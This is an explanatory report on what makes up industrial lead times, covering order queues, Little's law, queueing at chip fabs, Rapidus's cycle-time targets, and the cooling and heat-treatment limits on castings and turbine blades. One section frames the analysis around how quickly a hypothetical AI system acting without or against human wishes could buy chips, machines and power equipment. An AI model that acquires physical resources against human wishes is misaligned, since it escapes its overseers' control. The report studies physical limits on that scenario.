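# Process Time, Order Queues and Capacity Expansion in Industrial Lead Times

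## What an industrial lead time is made of

Lead time is the time between placing an order and receiving the product. For goods a supplier keeps in stock, it is little more than the delivery time. For heavy equipment, which manufacturers mostly build to order, it can run to years, and buyers of gas turbines and advanced chips have faced similar waits. A quoted lead time covers several kinds of work and waiting, and shortening one may not shorten the others.

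Large power transformers, which change the voltage of electricity on its way from power station to customer, can take far longer to obtain than to make. Companies surveyed for the International Energy Agency's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025) said that securing one now takes up to four years. The US Department of Energy (DOE 2014) put the manufacturing time at somewhat over six months. In 2010, when demand was weaker, American producers delivered on average 5 to 12 months after the order and foreign producers 6 to 16 months. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average lead time at around 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024, figures that NIAC, a US government advisory council, repeats in *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024).

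Most of the time added in those three years is probably waiting, much of it behind other customers, since copper did not become harder to wind. S&P Global notes that makers had cut capacity in an earlier slump, when a buyer could still get a transformer within months. Shortages of copper and of the special steel for transformer cores also delay deliveries, according to ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints as lead times extend* (2026), and adding floor space to the transformer factory does not relieve a steel shortage.

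### The parts

The most important parts of an industrial lead time are process time, the order queue and expansion time. Process time is the clock time during which people or machines work on the product, or it must dry, cool, cure or go through tests. The order queue is the time an accepted order waits behind earlier orders before the factory starts on it. Expansion time is the time from a decision to add capacity until that capacity produces sellable output.

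Expansion time determines how long a long queue can last, so it does not simply add to the other two components. A customer who orders one transformer today waits for a turn in an existing factory, not for a new one to be built. Hitachi Energy, one of the largest transformer makers, plans to open a new plant in South Boston, Virginia, in 2028, and until plants like it open, the existing ones have to work through the orders. Expansion also has lead times of its own, because the companies that make factory machinery have order queues too. A Hitachi Energy executive said in pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026) that the machinery for a transformer factory can take two to four years to procure.

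Around these sit some smaller parts, and DOE's account of buying a transformer has examples of each.

- Bidding comes first. The buyer sends out a specification, and the producers design to it, estimate a cost and submit offers. A producer must also prequalify before it may bid, which involves audits and factory inspections and can take several years. Strictly this happens before the order and so before the lead time begins, but a buyer with no approved suppliers has to live through it all the same.
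- Design follows, or continues. One industry source told DOE that factories build only about 1.3 transformers per design, so nearly every order brings fresh engineering.
- Bought-in parts arrive on their own schedules. Bushings, the insulated fittings that connect a transformer to its power lines, could take up to five months even in the market of that time.
- Transport ends the list. A transformer can weigh two or three times what a railway normally carries in one load, and DOE counted only about 30 of the special rail cars that can move one in the whole of North America.

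A quoted lead time may start at the first enquiry or the signed contract, and end when the goods leave the factory or when they reach the site. Two quotes for the same factory may therefore differ by several months.

### Waiting outside the factory and waiting inside it

The order queue ends when the factory starts work, but the half-built product still waits for a free machine, a worker with the right skill, or a part that has not arrived. Cycle time is the total time the product spends inside the factory, which is process time plus this in-factory waiting.

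Even specialists can confuse lead time with cycle time. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body of American chip makers, gave the lead time from order to delivery as up to 26 weeks. It had added the weeks needed to produce a wafer (the silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once) to the weeks needed to package and test the chips. An engineer at the chip maker Microchip pointed out on EmbeddedRelated that this sum is the cycle time, and that a customer whose order sits in a queue before production starts will wait longer. He adds that even the cycle time is largely waiting, because wafers spend most of their time in the factory queuing for machines.

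To shorten the wait in the order queue, a buyer can pay an earlier customer to give up a place, find a supplier with fewer orders, or hope for cancellations, but none of these speeds up a product already on the floor. To shorten in-factory waiting, the factory can give one job priority at every machine, keep spare parts in stock, or start fewer jobs at a time so that they get in each other's way less. However, the same engineer notes that for chips, the easy way to bring cycle time close to its minimum is to lower the production rate. Customers in the order queue then wait longer, even though products move through the factory quickly. Only increasing the factory's capacity, for instance by adding a second machine at the slowest step, shortens both waits.

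### The critical path

Some steps must follow one another and others can overlap, so the lead time is usually shorter than the sum of the step times. The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and it sets the shortest possible total time.

| Step | Weeks | Can start when |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 6 | the order arrives |
| Casing, from an outside foundry | 20 | the design is ready |
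| Shaft and impeller, in the pump maker's own shop | 8 | the design is ready |
| Assembly | 4 | casing and shaft are both there |
| Test run | 2 | assembly is complete |

The steps add up to 40 weeks, but the shop can machine the shaft while the foundry makes the casing. The critical path therefore runs through design, casing, assembly and test, and takes 32 weeks. The shaft has 12 weeks to spare.

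Suppose the customer pays to get the pump sooner. Overtime in the machine shop might cut the shaft from eight weeks to five, but the pump would arrive on the same day because the casing takes 20 weeks. Paying the foundry would help more. If 15 of its 20 weeks are its own order queue and only five are moulding, pouring and cooling, buying a place at the front cuts the casing to five weeks. The total lead time then falls by only 12 weeks, to 20, because the eight-week shaft is now the longer branch. Overtime on the shaft would now save three weeks, bringing the total to 17. A quicker designer could save up to six more, because both branches start from the drawings. The remaining 11 weeks or so are casting, assembly and testing. A second crew might speed up the assembly. If the test consists of running the pump at full load for 300 hours, spending more can't shorten it, though a customer in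 a hurry may accept fewer hours.

Transformer factories have overlaps of this kind. According to DOE, the maker must finish the steel tank before the core and windings come out of drying, because the dried parts start to take up moisture from the air again. Making the tank adds to the total lead time only if the tank is late and the rest of the work has to wait for it.

Work that can be done while an order waits in a queue does not add to the lead time. Suppose the pump maker's own workshop is full for the next 52 weeks. The 26 weeks of design and casing work can be done during that wait, so the pump arrives after 52 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 66 weeks, and faster design would not shorten the lead time. Removing the queue would cut the lead time to 32 weeks, saving 34 weeks rather than 52, because the design and casing would return to the critical path. Subtracting the queue from a quoted lead time therefore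 often underestimates the time needed to build the product.

### Little's law

Outsiders can rarely watch an order move through a factory. They can sometimes learn how many orders a company holds and how many it finishes in a year, and a result from queueing theory turns those two figures into a time:

items in the system = throughput × time in the system

Little's law, for which John Little published a proof in 1961, is L = λW, where L is the average number of unfinished items in the factory, λ is the rate at which items arrive, and W is the average time an item spends there. In a steady system, λ equals throughput, the amount the factory finishes per unit of time. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, give the example of a chip factory that starts 1,000 wafers a day and has 45,000 unfinished wafers on its floor. The average wafer therefore spends 45 days there, which can be calculated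 without tracking individual wafers. The law holds for averages regardless of the number of machines or the order in which the factory processes jobs.

Suppose a factory finishes 40 large machines a year and has a backlog of 130, counting every order it has accepted but not yet delivered. Dividing 130 by 40 gives an average time from order to completion of 3.25 years, or 39 months. The law also applies to any part of the system. If 30 of the 130 machines are under construction, the cycle time is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 years, or nine months. The other 100 have not been started, so the average wait in the order queue is 100 ÷ 40 = 2.5 years.

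Suppose the manager now decides that nine months is too long and allows only 20 machines on the floor at once. Little and Graves describe a release rule of this sort, under which a new job enters only when a finished one leaves. If the factory still completes 40 a year, the cycle time falls to six months. The ten machines that would have been on the floor are now in the queue outside, which grows from 30 months to 33, and the customer waits 39 months as before. A factory can therefore report a large improvement in cycle time that no buyer ever notices. (If the manager goes too far, some workstations run out of work, throughput drops and the customer is worse off.)

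For Little's law to hold in a factory that is never empty, Little and Graves require that the amount of work in it be about the same at the end of the period as at the start, and that the average age of that work be neither rising nor falling. They illustrate the second condition with a shop that always stocks 100 dolls and sells two a week, which suggests an average stay of 50 weeks. But one doll in ten arrives with a mauve hat, which hardly anyone will buy. After five years about half the stock has mauve hats, and the dolls that do sell have been leaving in less than 50 weeks. An order book could age in the same way if it filled up with orders that customers no longer pressed for. Dividing the backlog by output would then overstate the wait for a customer who did want the machine.

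Growth in the backlog, the other condition, is the common trouble in a shortage. Helbing, in *Production, Supply, and Traffic Systems*, who models factories with equations that he also applies to road traffic, gives a formula for it. If T is the wait facing a product that joins the queue now, then

rate of change of T = (arrivals now ÷ departures at the time when this product leaves) − 1

If the invented factory takes 60 orders a year and finishes 40, the ratio of orders to output is 1.5, and the wait for a new customer grows by half a year every year. The ratio should use the factory's output at the time today's order is finished. If the factory can build 60 machines a year by then, the ratio is 1 and the wait stops growing. In this case expansion time affects the customer's lead time, because new capacity helps her only if it opens before her turn comes.

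### A buyer with money and fast thinking

Lead times matter to a dispute about advanced AI, because an AI system that wanted to act without human help, or against human wishes, would have to wait for machines, chips and power equipment. Some writers expect industry to grow very fast once AI can do the work of people. The AI Frontiers essay *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* puts the doubling time of physical output in a fully automated economy at roughly a year. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) write that even with unlimited money, a robot maker needs a building, a working production line and parts from suppliers, and that a new factory takes six to nine months at the very best in China and two years or more in most Western countries. But they assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the effort, and they leave open what a superintelligent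 AI in charge would change.

To find out how much lead times would change, we can imagine the same customer, the "fast buyer", ordering from every factory. The fast buyer can outbid any other customer and needs almost no time for planning and design. It is bound by the same physics as everyone else, so resin cures and steel cools no faster for it. It owns no factories, so it must buy from existing ones or wait while somebody builds more.

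In the invented factory above, the fast buyer might order a single machine and pay to go first. If the customers ahead will sell their places, this removes up to 30 months of order queue. The nine months on the factory floor remain, though some of that time is waiting that priority could also cut. The buyer must also wait for any design work and bought-in parts that would otherwise have been dealt with during the queue. But an order for 200 machines would take the factory's entire output of 40 a year for five years, even if every other customer stepped aside.

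## Chips: how long a wafer is worked on and how long it waits

Once a chip order reaches the front of the order queue, the factory (called a fab) starts its wafers. The fast buyer could pay for priority and hope to remove much of the waiting that follows, though how much depends on how long the machines need to process the wafers.

Fabs build chips in layers. For each layer, machines lay down a film, print a pattern on it with light (lithography), etch away the parts the pattern leaves exposed, and clean and inspect the wafer. The machines cost too much for a fab to own a separate set for every layer, so each wafer returns to the same ones many times. The trade magazine Semiconductor Digest describes an older fab whose products needed 263 steps on average and could return to the same group of machines six to 14 times. A wafer on its third layer may therefore queue behind one on its thirtieth.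 Wafers travel in lots, usually 25 to a box.

### Process time, X-factor and days per mask layer

An engineer finds the process time by adding up how long a machine needs for a lot at each step on the product's route. Suppose a product needs 400 steps and a lot spends an average of 1.5 hours on a machine at each. The process time is 600 hours, or 25 days. If lots take 75 days to get through the fab, the X-factor (cycle time divided by process time) is 3, so a lot spends two hours waiting or travelling for every hour on a machine.

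Days per mask layer seems to be the more common measure, according to FabTime (2007), a company that sells cycle-time software to fabs. It is the cycle time divided by the number of masked layers in the product, where a mask is the plate that carries the pattern for one lithography exposure. With 50 masks, the product above takes 1.5 days per mask layer. Dividing 1.5 by the X-factor of 3 gives an average process time of half a day per layer. FabTime uses the same 3 and 1.5 as an illustration, and at the time it knew of no published figure for process time per layer. A fab can calculate days per mask layer without knowing the process time, but the measure is poor for comparing generations of chips, because a layer of a newer chip can take far more work than a layer of an older one.

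Adding up logged machine times can give the wrong process time. Operators sometimes log a lot into and out of a machine at the same time, which makes the step look shorter than it was. A finished lot may also sit in the machine until somebody unloads it, which makes the step look longer. Some fabs instead time a hand-carry lot, which staff take from machine to machine so that it hardly waits. In FabTime's experience, even fabs that are good at this take about 1.2 times the process time to finish such a lot.

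Process time also depends on the size of the lot. If a machine handles wafers one at a time and needs four minutes for each, a lot of 25 occupies it for 100 minutes, all of which count as process time. The machine works on each wafer for only four of those minutes, and the wafer sits in the box for the other 96. Smaller lots would cut this process time without making the machine faster.

A fab can also estimate its X-factor by counting lots, without knowing any process times. By Little's law, cycle time is the number of lots in the fab divided by throughput, and process time is the number of lots on machines divided by throughput. The throughput cancels, so the X-factor is roughly the total number of lots divided by the number on machines. FabTime recommends counting at least 30 times over several days.

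### A year of data from a Bosch fab

Dizbin (2020), in *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times*, measured waiting and processing times using 2018 data from the Bosch plant in Reutlingen, Germany, which makes sensors for cars and consumer electronics on 200 mm wafers. The data follow 16,305 lots over 500 machines. At every step, the plant's computers recorded when the lot left the previous machine, entered the new one and came out. Waiting is the time between leaving one machine and entering the next, including any transport, and processing is the time from entry to exit.

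Half of the lots spent more than 70% of their cycle time waiting, which corresponds to an X-factor of at least 3.3. The share ranged from about 40% to 90% across individual lots. Dizbin also used a clustering algorithm to sort the lots into six groups with similar processing times. The table gives the median for each group. The medians are probably in days, since the thesis reports 15 to 100 days for most lots, and the last column is calculated by division.

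| Group | Process time | Waiting time | Cycle time | Cycle ÷ process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 | 13.2 | 21.4 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 11.2 | 33.6 | 45.8 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 13.1 | 23.4 | 37.5 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 17.4 | 40.6 | 58.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 20.0 | 57.6 | 79.1 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 20.7 | 46.8 | 68.5 | 3.3 |

The lots in group 3 needed about two more days of machine time than those in group 2, but they left the fab eight days sooner. The queues on a product's route can affect its lead time more than the amount of work it needs.

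Waiting times also varied between the layers of a product. Some layers had a median wait of more than 40 hours. Two layers, labelled MC and KG, both went through the etching machines, but lots in the MC layer waited much longer there. Products had between 13 and 43 layers. Dizbin does not match the groups to layer counts, but if the quickest group had about 13 layers and the slowest about 43, each layer took 1.6 to 1.8 days, including roughly half a day of processing. That is a guess, though it is close to FabTime's illustration.

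Little's law gives a rough check. The fab started about 46 lots a day, so if the average lot stayed 50 days, about 2,300 lots were inside at any time. With lots spending 30% of their time on machines, about 700 were being processed at once. That is plausible for 500 machines, because furnaces and some other machines hold several lots at a time.

The process times in the table are probably too long. They include loading, recipe changes (a recipe is a machine's program for a step) and sometimes breakdowns, and a wafer lot may wait inside a machine before its turn. The data also come from one fab making fairly simple chips, and the balance between work and waiting may differ in a fab making advanced processors.

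### Why wafers wait

Some machines process many lots together, so lots wait for others to arrive. INFICON, which makes instruments and software for fabs, gives the example of a furnace that takes up to eight lots and needs eight hours, with a new lot arriving every two hours. If the operators always wait for a full load, the first lot to arrive waits 14 hours, the last doesn't wait, and the average is seven. If they start the furnace with whatever is there as soon as it is empty, it runs with four lots and the average wait drops to three hours. This works because the furnace has spare capacity. When lots arrive at nearly the rate the furnace can handle, running it half empty creates a queue.

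Changeovers also cause waiting. A machine that implants ions in wafers needs a long set-up whenever it switches to a very different recipe, so operators prefer to run all the lots of one kind first while the others wait. Some steps must also start within a limited time after cleaning, so the fab holds lots back from cleaning until the machine for the later step is free. A fab manager told FabTime (2023) that this hides bottlenecks, because the lots pile up in front of a machine that isn't causing the delay.

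Of the 17.2 million steps in the Bosch records, 10.3 million were for lots meant for sale. The other 40% were for test lots, engineering lots and others used to check machines or develop new processes. These lots take up machine time and wait in the same queues as the lots meant for sale.

A lower production rate would remove most of this waiting, but the machines are so expensive that managers push as many lots through as they can.

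### Kingman's approximation

In 1961 the British mathematician John Kingman published a formula for the average wait in front of a busy machine:

waiting time ≈ u ÷ (1 − u) × (a² + s²) ÷ 2 × t

- t is the average process time of a lot at that machine.
- u is the utilisation, the share of its available time for which the machine is busy. A machine that works 80% of the clock but is only available for 85% of it has a utilisation of 94%.
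- a measures how irregularly lots arrive. It is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by the average gap, so it is zero if lots come at perfectly regular intervals and about one if they come at random.
- s measures in the same way how much the process time varies from lot to lot.

In the Bosch fab, s was between 0.2 and 0.7 for most machines and a was between 0.8 and 1.8, most often about 1. With a = 1 and s = 0.5, the middle factor is (1 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.625. The table gives the wait for a machine that needs one hour per lot. The last column gives the wait for five identical machines that share one queue. It uses a standard extension of the formula to m machines, which replaces u ÷ (1 − u) with u^(√(2(m+1)) − 1) ÷ (m(1 − u)).

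| Utilisation | u ÷ (1 − u) | Wait, one machine | Wait, group of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 1.5 hours | 0.2 hours |
| 85% | 5.7 | 3.5 hours | 0.6 hours |
| 95% | 19 | 11.9 hours | 2.2 hours |

Raising a machine's utilization from 70% to 95% adds about a third to its output but makes the wait eight times as long, because the machine needs spare time to recover from disturbances. A machine that is 70% busy works off one extra lot in a little over three hours on average. At 95% that takes 20 hours, and another disturbance usually occurs in that time.

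Irregularity affects the wait about as much as utilisation does. At 85% utilisation, the wait at one machine is 1.9 hours with the steadiest values in the Bosch ranges (a = 0.8, s = 0.2) and 10.6 hours with the least steady (a = 1.8, s = 0.7). A fab with steadier arrivals could therefore run its machines at higher utilisation with the same cycle time. The Bosch fab released most of its new lots between nine in the evening and nine in the morning, so lots arrived unevenly at its first machines.

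Kingman's formula is only a guide for a whole fab. It assumes that each arrival and each process time is independent of the one before, but Dizbin found that long process times at the Bosch machines tended to follow other long ones. This lengthens the wait much as more variation would, so the formula would underestimate the wait.

INFICON's *Rethinking Cycle Time Drivers in High-Mix Semiconductor Fabs* analysed a year and a half of data from a fab and found that cycle time was only weakly related to utilisation. The correlation was −0.10, meaning that busier machines tended to have very slightly shorter cycle times. Variation in process time had a slightly stronger correlation, 0.13, though the figure for single types of equipment ranged from −0.24 to 0.83. A correlation of 0.1 explains only about 1% of the variation in cycle time, so the study mostly shows how much the data did not capture.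 INFICON suggests that the link with utilisation is weak partly because the fab sends more staff to busy machines, which hides the effect of the load. Kingman's formula describes what happens without that extra staff, so the finding may not contradict it.

### Hot lots

A fab can move a lot to the front of the queue at every machine on its route. It still has to wait for the lot already on the machine, because nobody stops a half-finished step. For random arrivals, queueing theory gives simple formulas for this case, with h for the share of the machine's time that goes to hot lots:

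wait of a hot lot = u × (1 + s²) ÷ 2 × t ÷ (1 − h)

wait of an ordinary lot = wait of a hot lot ÷ (1 − u)

On the single machine in the table, at 85% utilisation, lots wait 3.5 hours on average if none has priority. If 5% of the lots are hot, they wait 33 minutes each, and the other lots wait about nine minutes longer than before. If half the lots are hot, the hot ones wait 55 minutes and the others more than six hours. The average over all lots is 3.5 hours in both cases because, as FabTime explains, priority only moves waiting time from some lots to others. The average stays the same as long as the hot lots cause no extra set-ups or half-empty furnaces. In practice they often do, and the average wait then rises.

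Hand-carry lots avoid even the 33 minutes, because staff carry them to the next machine, which may stand idle until they arrive. If FabTime's 1.2 applied to the Bosch lots, a hand-carry lot from group 1 would take about nine days rather than 21, and one from group 5 about 24 days rather than 79. The saving across the six groups would be between 56% and 71%. FabTime warns that the figure will probably be higher than 1.2 once a fab has more than one or two such lots at once.

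Urgent orders can greatly delay all the others. In 2023 Intel said that its fabs handled urgent orders two to three times as often as its competitors' fabs, and that this reduced its output by 8% to 10%, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that FabTime quotes. Intel had no reason to understate the loss, because it was explaining why its own product divisions would have to pay for such orders in future, but the figure is plausible. If a machine at 85% utilisation loses 8% of its available hours to set-ups and idle waiting, the same work fills 92% of the remaining hours. By Kingman's formula, the wait then rises from 3.5 hours to 7.6.

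A fab can easily give priority to one lot for a buyer in a hurry, but giving it to a thousand is very difficult. If a buyer wanted half of a fab's output as hot lots, those lots would mostly wait behind each other.

### Rapidus and single-wafer processing

Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 to make advanced chips, wants to compete on speed. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2025, it said that a wafer at the 2nm generation typically takes 120 days and gave targets for its own fab of 50 days, or 15 for a hot lot (van Gerven, 2025, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*). The company plans to begin mass production in the second half of its 2027 fiscal year.

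Rapidus expects to save time by processing wafers one at a time at every step, including the heating and cleaning steps that other fabs do in large batches. In a hypothetical example, a furnace processes 200 wafers in eight hours, and a single-wafer machine takes five minutes per wafer. A lot of 25 wafers spends eight hours in the furnace, plus the time it takes to collect the other seven lots, but only about two hours in the single-wafer machine. The furnace finishes 25 wafers an hour and the single-wafer machine finishes 12, so the fab needs about two single-wafer machines to match one furnace.

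The main objection to single-wafer processing is its lower throughput. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* points out that some single-wafer tools process fewer wafers than batch tools, which makes production more expensive and could even lengthen the cycle time. Whether the cycle time grows depends on how many machines Rapidus buys. With too few, each one runs close to its limit, and wafers can easily wait longer for a machine than they would have spent in a batch furnace. The article adds that moving wafers individually through every step creates overhead and that the equipment is more complex. Rapidus answers that it will find defects sooner and improve its processes faster, since every wafer can produce data separately.

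The public evidence for the speed gain is thin. *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ishimaru, 2024), a set of slides by a Rapidus executive, shows a simulation that compares a fab with mixed batch and single-wafer tools, a fab with only single-wafer tools, and one that also cuts the lot from 25 wafers to 13. The slide marks reductions of between 15% and 60% but does not make clear what each measures. Going from 120 days to 50 is a cut of 58%, close to the largest figure, but the slides don't connect the two. The simulation comes from a paper published in 2000 by A. Koike, presumably the Atsuyoshi Koike who now runs Rapidus, so it predates 2nm chips by two decades.

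Smaller lots do not always get through a fab faster. Hallas, Kim and colleagues (1996), in *An Investigation of Operating Methods for 0.25 Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing*, simulated a fab with 168 main machines and tried lots of 12, 24 and 48 wafers. The lots of 12 took longer than the lots of 24. Several kinds of machine needed a set-up for each lot, so halving the lot doubled the set-ups per wafer and used up capacity. The team had balanced the line for lots of 25 and left the set-up times unchanged, which put small lots at a disadvantage. A fab designed for small lots could do better, but it would have to eliminate most of the set-ups.

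Rapidus reported measurements from working 2nm transistors 12 days after it put its first lot into the fab, according to Converge Digest (2025). Those 12 days are not the cycle time of a finished chip, because the many layers of wiring are built after the transistors. The fab was also nearly empty, so the lot did not have to queue.

For the same reason, a short cycle time in the first months of production would show little about how fast the fab will be once it is full. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* says the fab will start at about 6,000 wafers a month and that Rapidus aims to reach 25,000 within the first year. Rapidus had not signed a large customer or published a yield (the share of chips that work). Its costs will come down only if it fills the fab, which would bring the queues back.

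### The lowest cycle time

For chips like the Bosch sensors, the estimate for a hand-carry lot was 9 to 25 days, depending on the product. This report has no comparable measurements for the most advanced chips, but Rapidus calls 120 days typical. If the X-factor in those fabs is similar to the Bosch range of 2.7 to 4.1, the process time is between 29 and 44 days, and a hand-carry lot at 1.2 times the process time would take 35 to 53 days. A buyer who wanted one lot quickly from an existing fab could therefore expect to wait five to eight weeks, or less if the fab were willing to split the lot into smaller ones.

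Priority alone does not get close to 15 days. With the same factor of 1.2, the process time would have to fall to 12.5 days, less than half of the lowest estimate above. The fab could only do this by replacing its batch steps and using small lots, so that a wafer no longer waits in a box while the machine works on the others.

An advanced chip takes very roughly 1,000 steps, counting cleaning and inspection, so Rapidus's figure of 15 days allows about 22 minutes for each, including moving the wafer to the next machine and loading it. At 15 minutes a step the total is a little over ten days, and at 30 minutes it is three weeks. Many single-wafer steps take only minutes, so Rapidus's figure looks possible for a few wafers in a fab built for the purpose, but much below ten days seems unlikely with anything like today's processes. The buyer also needs the wafers cut, packaged and tested. Dizbin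 puts the wafer stage at more than 75% of total production time, so these later stages could add up to a third to the wafer time if they kept their usual proportion.

Even without queues, a wafer would have to go through almost all its steps in sequence. Ten more lithography machines would shorten the lithography queue, but a wafer can be in only one machine at a time, and each layer must be in place before the next can start.

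## Casting and curing: steps limited by heat flow and chemistry

A steel casting cooling in its mould or a concrete wall hardening in its form needs time but no machine, whereas wafers in a chip factory spend most of their time waiting for machines. Cooling and curing count as process time because they must finish before the next step can start. How long they take depends mostly on how thick the part is and how hot it may safely get, so adding a second crew or moving the order to the front of the queue can't shorten them.

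### Thickness squared

When a hot steel slab cools, the heat at its centre has to cross all the metal in between before it can leave through the surface. A rough rule for the time this takes is

t ≈ L² ÷ α

where L is the distance from the centre to the surface and α is the thermal diffusivity, which measures how fast temperature differences even out in a material. It is about 7 mm² per second for hot steel and about 1 mm² per second for concrete. After the time t, the centre of a flat slab has gone through roughly nine-tenths of its change in temperature.

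A slab twice as thick has twice as much heat behind each square metre of surface. The heat also has twice as far to go, so it flows half as fast for the same difference in temperature. Cooling therefore takes four times as long. A steel plate 20 mm thick (L = 10 mm) takes 14 seconds to cool, while a slab one metre thick takes about ten hours.

The square rule applies when the surface cools quickly, as it does under a water spray. A thin plate in still air loses heat so slowly that its inside stays at nearly the same temperature as its surface, and its cooling time therefore grows only in proportion to its thickness. Moisture leaving a drying part also follows the square rule, but with a much smaller α, so drying usually takes far longer than cooling.

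A casting must also get rid of the heat that metal gives off as it freezes. Chvorinov's rule, which the engineer Nicolas Chvorinov published in 1940, gives the time a casting needs to become solid:

t = C × (V ÷ A)²

V is the volume of the casting, A is its surface area, and C is a constant for the metal and the mould. In a sand mould, the sand is the main limit on heat flow because it conducts heat far worse than metal does. The sand next to the casting warms up first and later heat has to travel further, so the total heat the sand absorbs grows only with the square root of time. A casting with twice as much metal per square metre of surface therefore takes four times as long to solidify.

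The constant can be calculated with a formula in aPriori's *Cool Formulas*, part of the manual for a program that estimates manufacturing costs:

C = (ρ × H ÷ ΔT)² × π ÷ (4 × k × d × c)

Here ρ and H are the density and heat of fusion of the metal, and ΔT is the pouring temperature minus the mould temperature. For the sand, k is the conductivity, d the density and c the specific heat. Typical values for steel (7,800 kg/m³, 270 kJ/kg and a ΔT of 1,525 °C) and for sand (0.6 W/m·K, 1,500 kg/m³ and 1,150 J/kg·K) give a constant of about 145 seconds per square centimetre. For a wide plate, V ÷ A is half the thickness.

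| Thickness of steel plate | V ÷ A | Time to solidify in sand |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 1 cm | 2.4 minutes |
| 10 cm | 5 cm | 1 hour |
| 40 cm | 20 cm | 16 hours |
| 1 m | 50 cm | 4.2 days |

The 40 cm plate is 20 times as thick as the 2 cm plate and takes 400 times as long to solidify. It is still glowing at that point, and the foundry has to leave it in the sand for longer so that it doesn't crack or warp.

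Chvorinov's rule is less reliable for complicated shapes. *The Effect of Casting Shape and Size on Solidification Time* (Tiryakioǧlu, Tiryakioǧlu and colleagues) adds a shape factor to the rule. On twelve sets of published data, the modified rule predicted solidification times at least as well as the original.

### A single-crystal turbine blade

The first blades behind the burners of a gas turbine work in gas at around 1,600 °C, which is above the melting point of their metal, and survive only because they are cooled. Many manufacturers cast them as a single crystal of nickel alloy, because the boundaries between crystals in ordinary metal make it easier for a hot blade to stretch slowly under load, which engineers call creep. Only a few companies can cast such blades at industrial scale, and IWR Online, in *Gas-Fired Power Plants* (2026), describes the blades as a main bottleneck in the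 supply of turbines.

Workers first mould a wax copy of the blade around a ceramic core, which will later leave hollow cooling passages in the metal. In *Fabrication and Characterization of the Newly Developed Superalloys Based on Inconel 740*, a study of other nickel-alloy castings, the wax cooled in its die for about seven minutes. Workers then join the wax parts into a cluster.

A robot or a worker dips the cluster into a ceramic slurry, lets it drain and sprinkles it with ceramic grains. Each layer has to dry before the next dip. To make model blades of the kind used in aircraft engines, Gancarczyk, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) applied nine layers and dried the mould for three days (*Evaluation of the Influence of Primary and Secondary Crystal Orientations*). Other foundries take longer. According to Kügelgen's *From 7 days to 7 hours* (2008), conventional drying takes up to a day per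 layer, so a shell can take a week or more, 95% of which is drying.

Foundries have a reason to dry ceramic shells slowly, because water that evaporates too quickly can crack the shell or make its layers separate, according to *Thermal and Structural Behavior of Investment Casting Molds* (Małek, Kluczyński and colleagues, 2025). Shells also need enough time to dry. In REMET's *Drying of Ceramic Shells*, a supplier's account of its own tests, sample bars still held about 36% of their water after one hour and 11% after two, and the bars dried for only that long were much weaker than the others. Foundry Trade Journal's *Flying High*, an account of a visit to the Rolls-Royce foundry in Derby, describes robots that apply five to eight coats in a cycle of about two hours, presumably two hours per coat.

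Steam then melts out the wax, and a furnace fires the shell. Pouring takes almost no time. *Effect of Solidification Behavior on Microstructures and Mechanical Properties of Ni-Cr-Fe Superalloy* describes an ordinary casting with many crystals. The mould spent 20 hours at 1,000 °C before the metal was poured in seven seconds, and the shell was broken off ten hours later.

A single-crystal blade also needs a slow withdrawal. The mould stands on a cold plate inside a vacuum furnace, and after the pour a motor lowers it out of the hot zone into a cold one. The metal freezes from the bottom up, and a narrow passage below the blade lets only one crystal through. If the mould moves too fast, new crystals can form higher up. Gancarczyk and colleagues used speeds of 1 and 3 mm a minute and give 1 to 5 mm a minute as the usual range in industry. A casting 250 mm tall, the length of their test rods,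 takes a little over four hours at the slower speed and 83 minutes at the faster one. Here the time is proportional to height, so a large power-station blade takes longer, but not enormously longer.

After casting, the blade goes back into a furnace for almost two days. Nickel alloys freeze in branching crystals called dendrites, and the metal between the branches has a different composition from the branches themselves. Heat treatment gives the atoms time to spread out evenly. Gancarczyk and colleagues held their castings at seven temperatures, from 1,240 °C up to 1,318 °C, for 17 hours in all. They raised the temperature in steps because the uneven metal could have partly melted if heated straight to the top temperature. Two further holds, of six and 20 hours, grew the tiny particles that make the alloy strong and brought the total to 43 hours, not counting heating and cooling. Some newer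 alloys contain more of the heavy elements that move slowly, and one of them, CMSX-10, needs about 45 hours for the first stage alone.

A blade wall a few millimetres thick heats through in about a second, so this step is limited by diffusion rather than heat flow. The atoms only have to cross the gap between neighbouring dendrite branches, a fraction of a millimetre, but they move extremely slowly through solid metal at these temperatures. The time they take grows with the square of the distance, so halving the gap would cut it to about a quarter.

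The remaining steps are machining, coating and inspection. According to Manufacturing Magazine (2018), coating took three weeks when a blade maker in Mexico sent its blades to Connecticut, and two to three days after it moved the work to a plant 400 yards away. The Derby foundry inspects every metal part using methods including penetrant dye and X-rays.

The table adds these up. The wax, machining and inspection times are guesses, apart from the seven minutes in the die.

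| Step | Shorter estimate (hours) | Longer estimate (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Wax pattern and assembly | 4 | 8 |
| Building and drying the shell | 72 | 216 |
| Melting out the wax, firing the shell | 2 | 20 |
| Pouring and withdrawal | 1.5 | 4 |
| Cooling and removing the shell | 10 | 10 |
| Heat treatment | 43 | 43 |
| Machining | 24 | 120 |
| Coating | 48 | 72 |
| Inspection | 8 | 24 |
| Total | 212.5 (9 days) | 517 (22 days) |

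Shell drying and heat treatment account for about half of the total in both columns. The coating figure is a turnaround time, so it includes some waiting. The table leaves out the ceramic core, which the foundry can buy in advance, and dissolving the core out of the finished casting, which probably adds a day or so.

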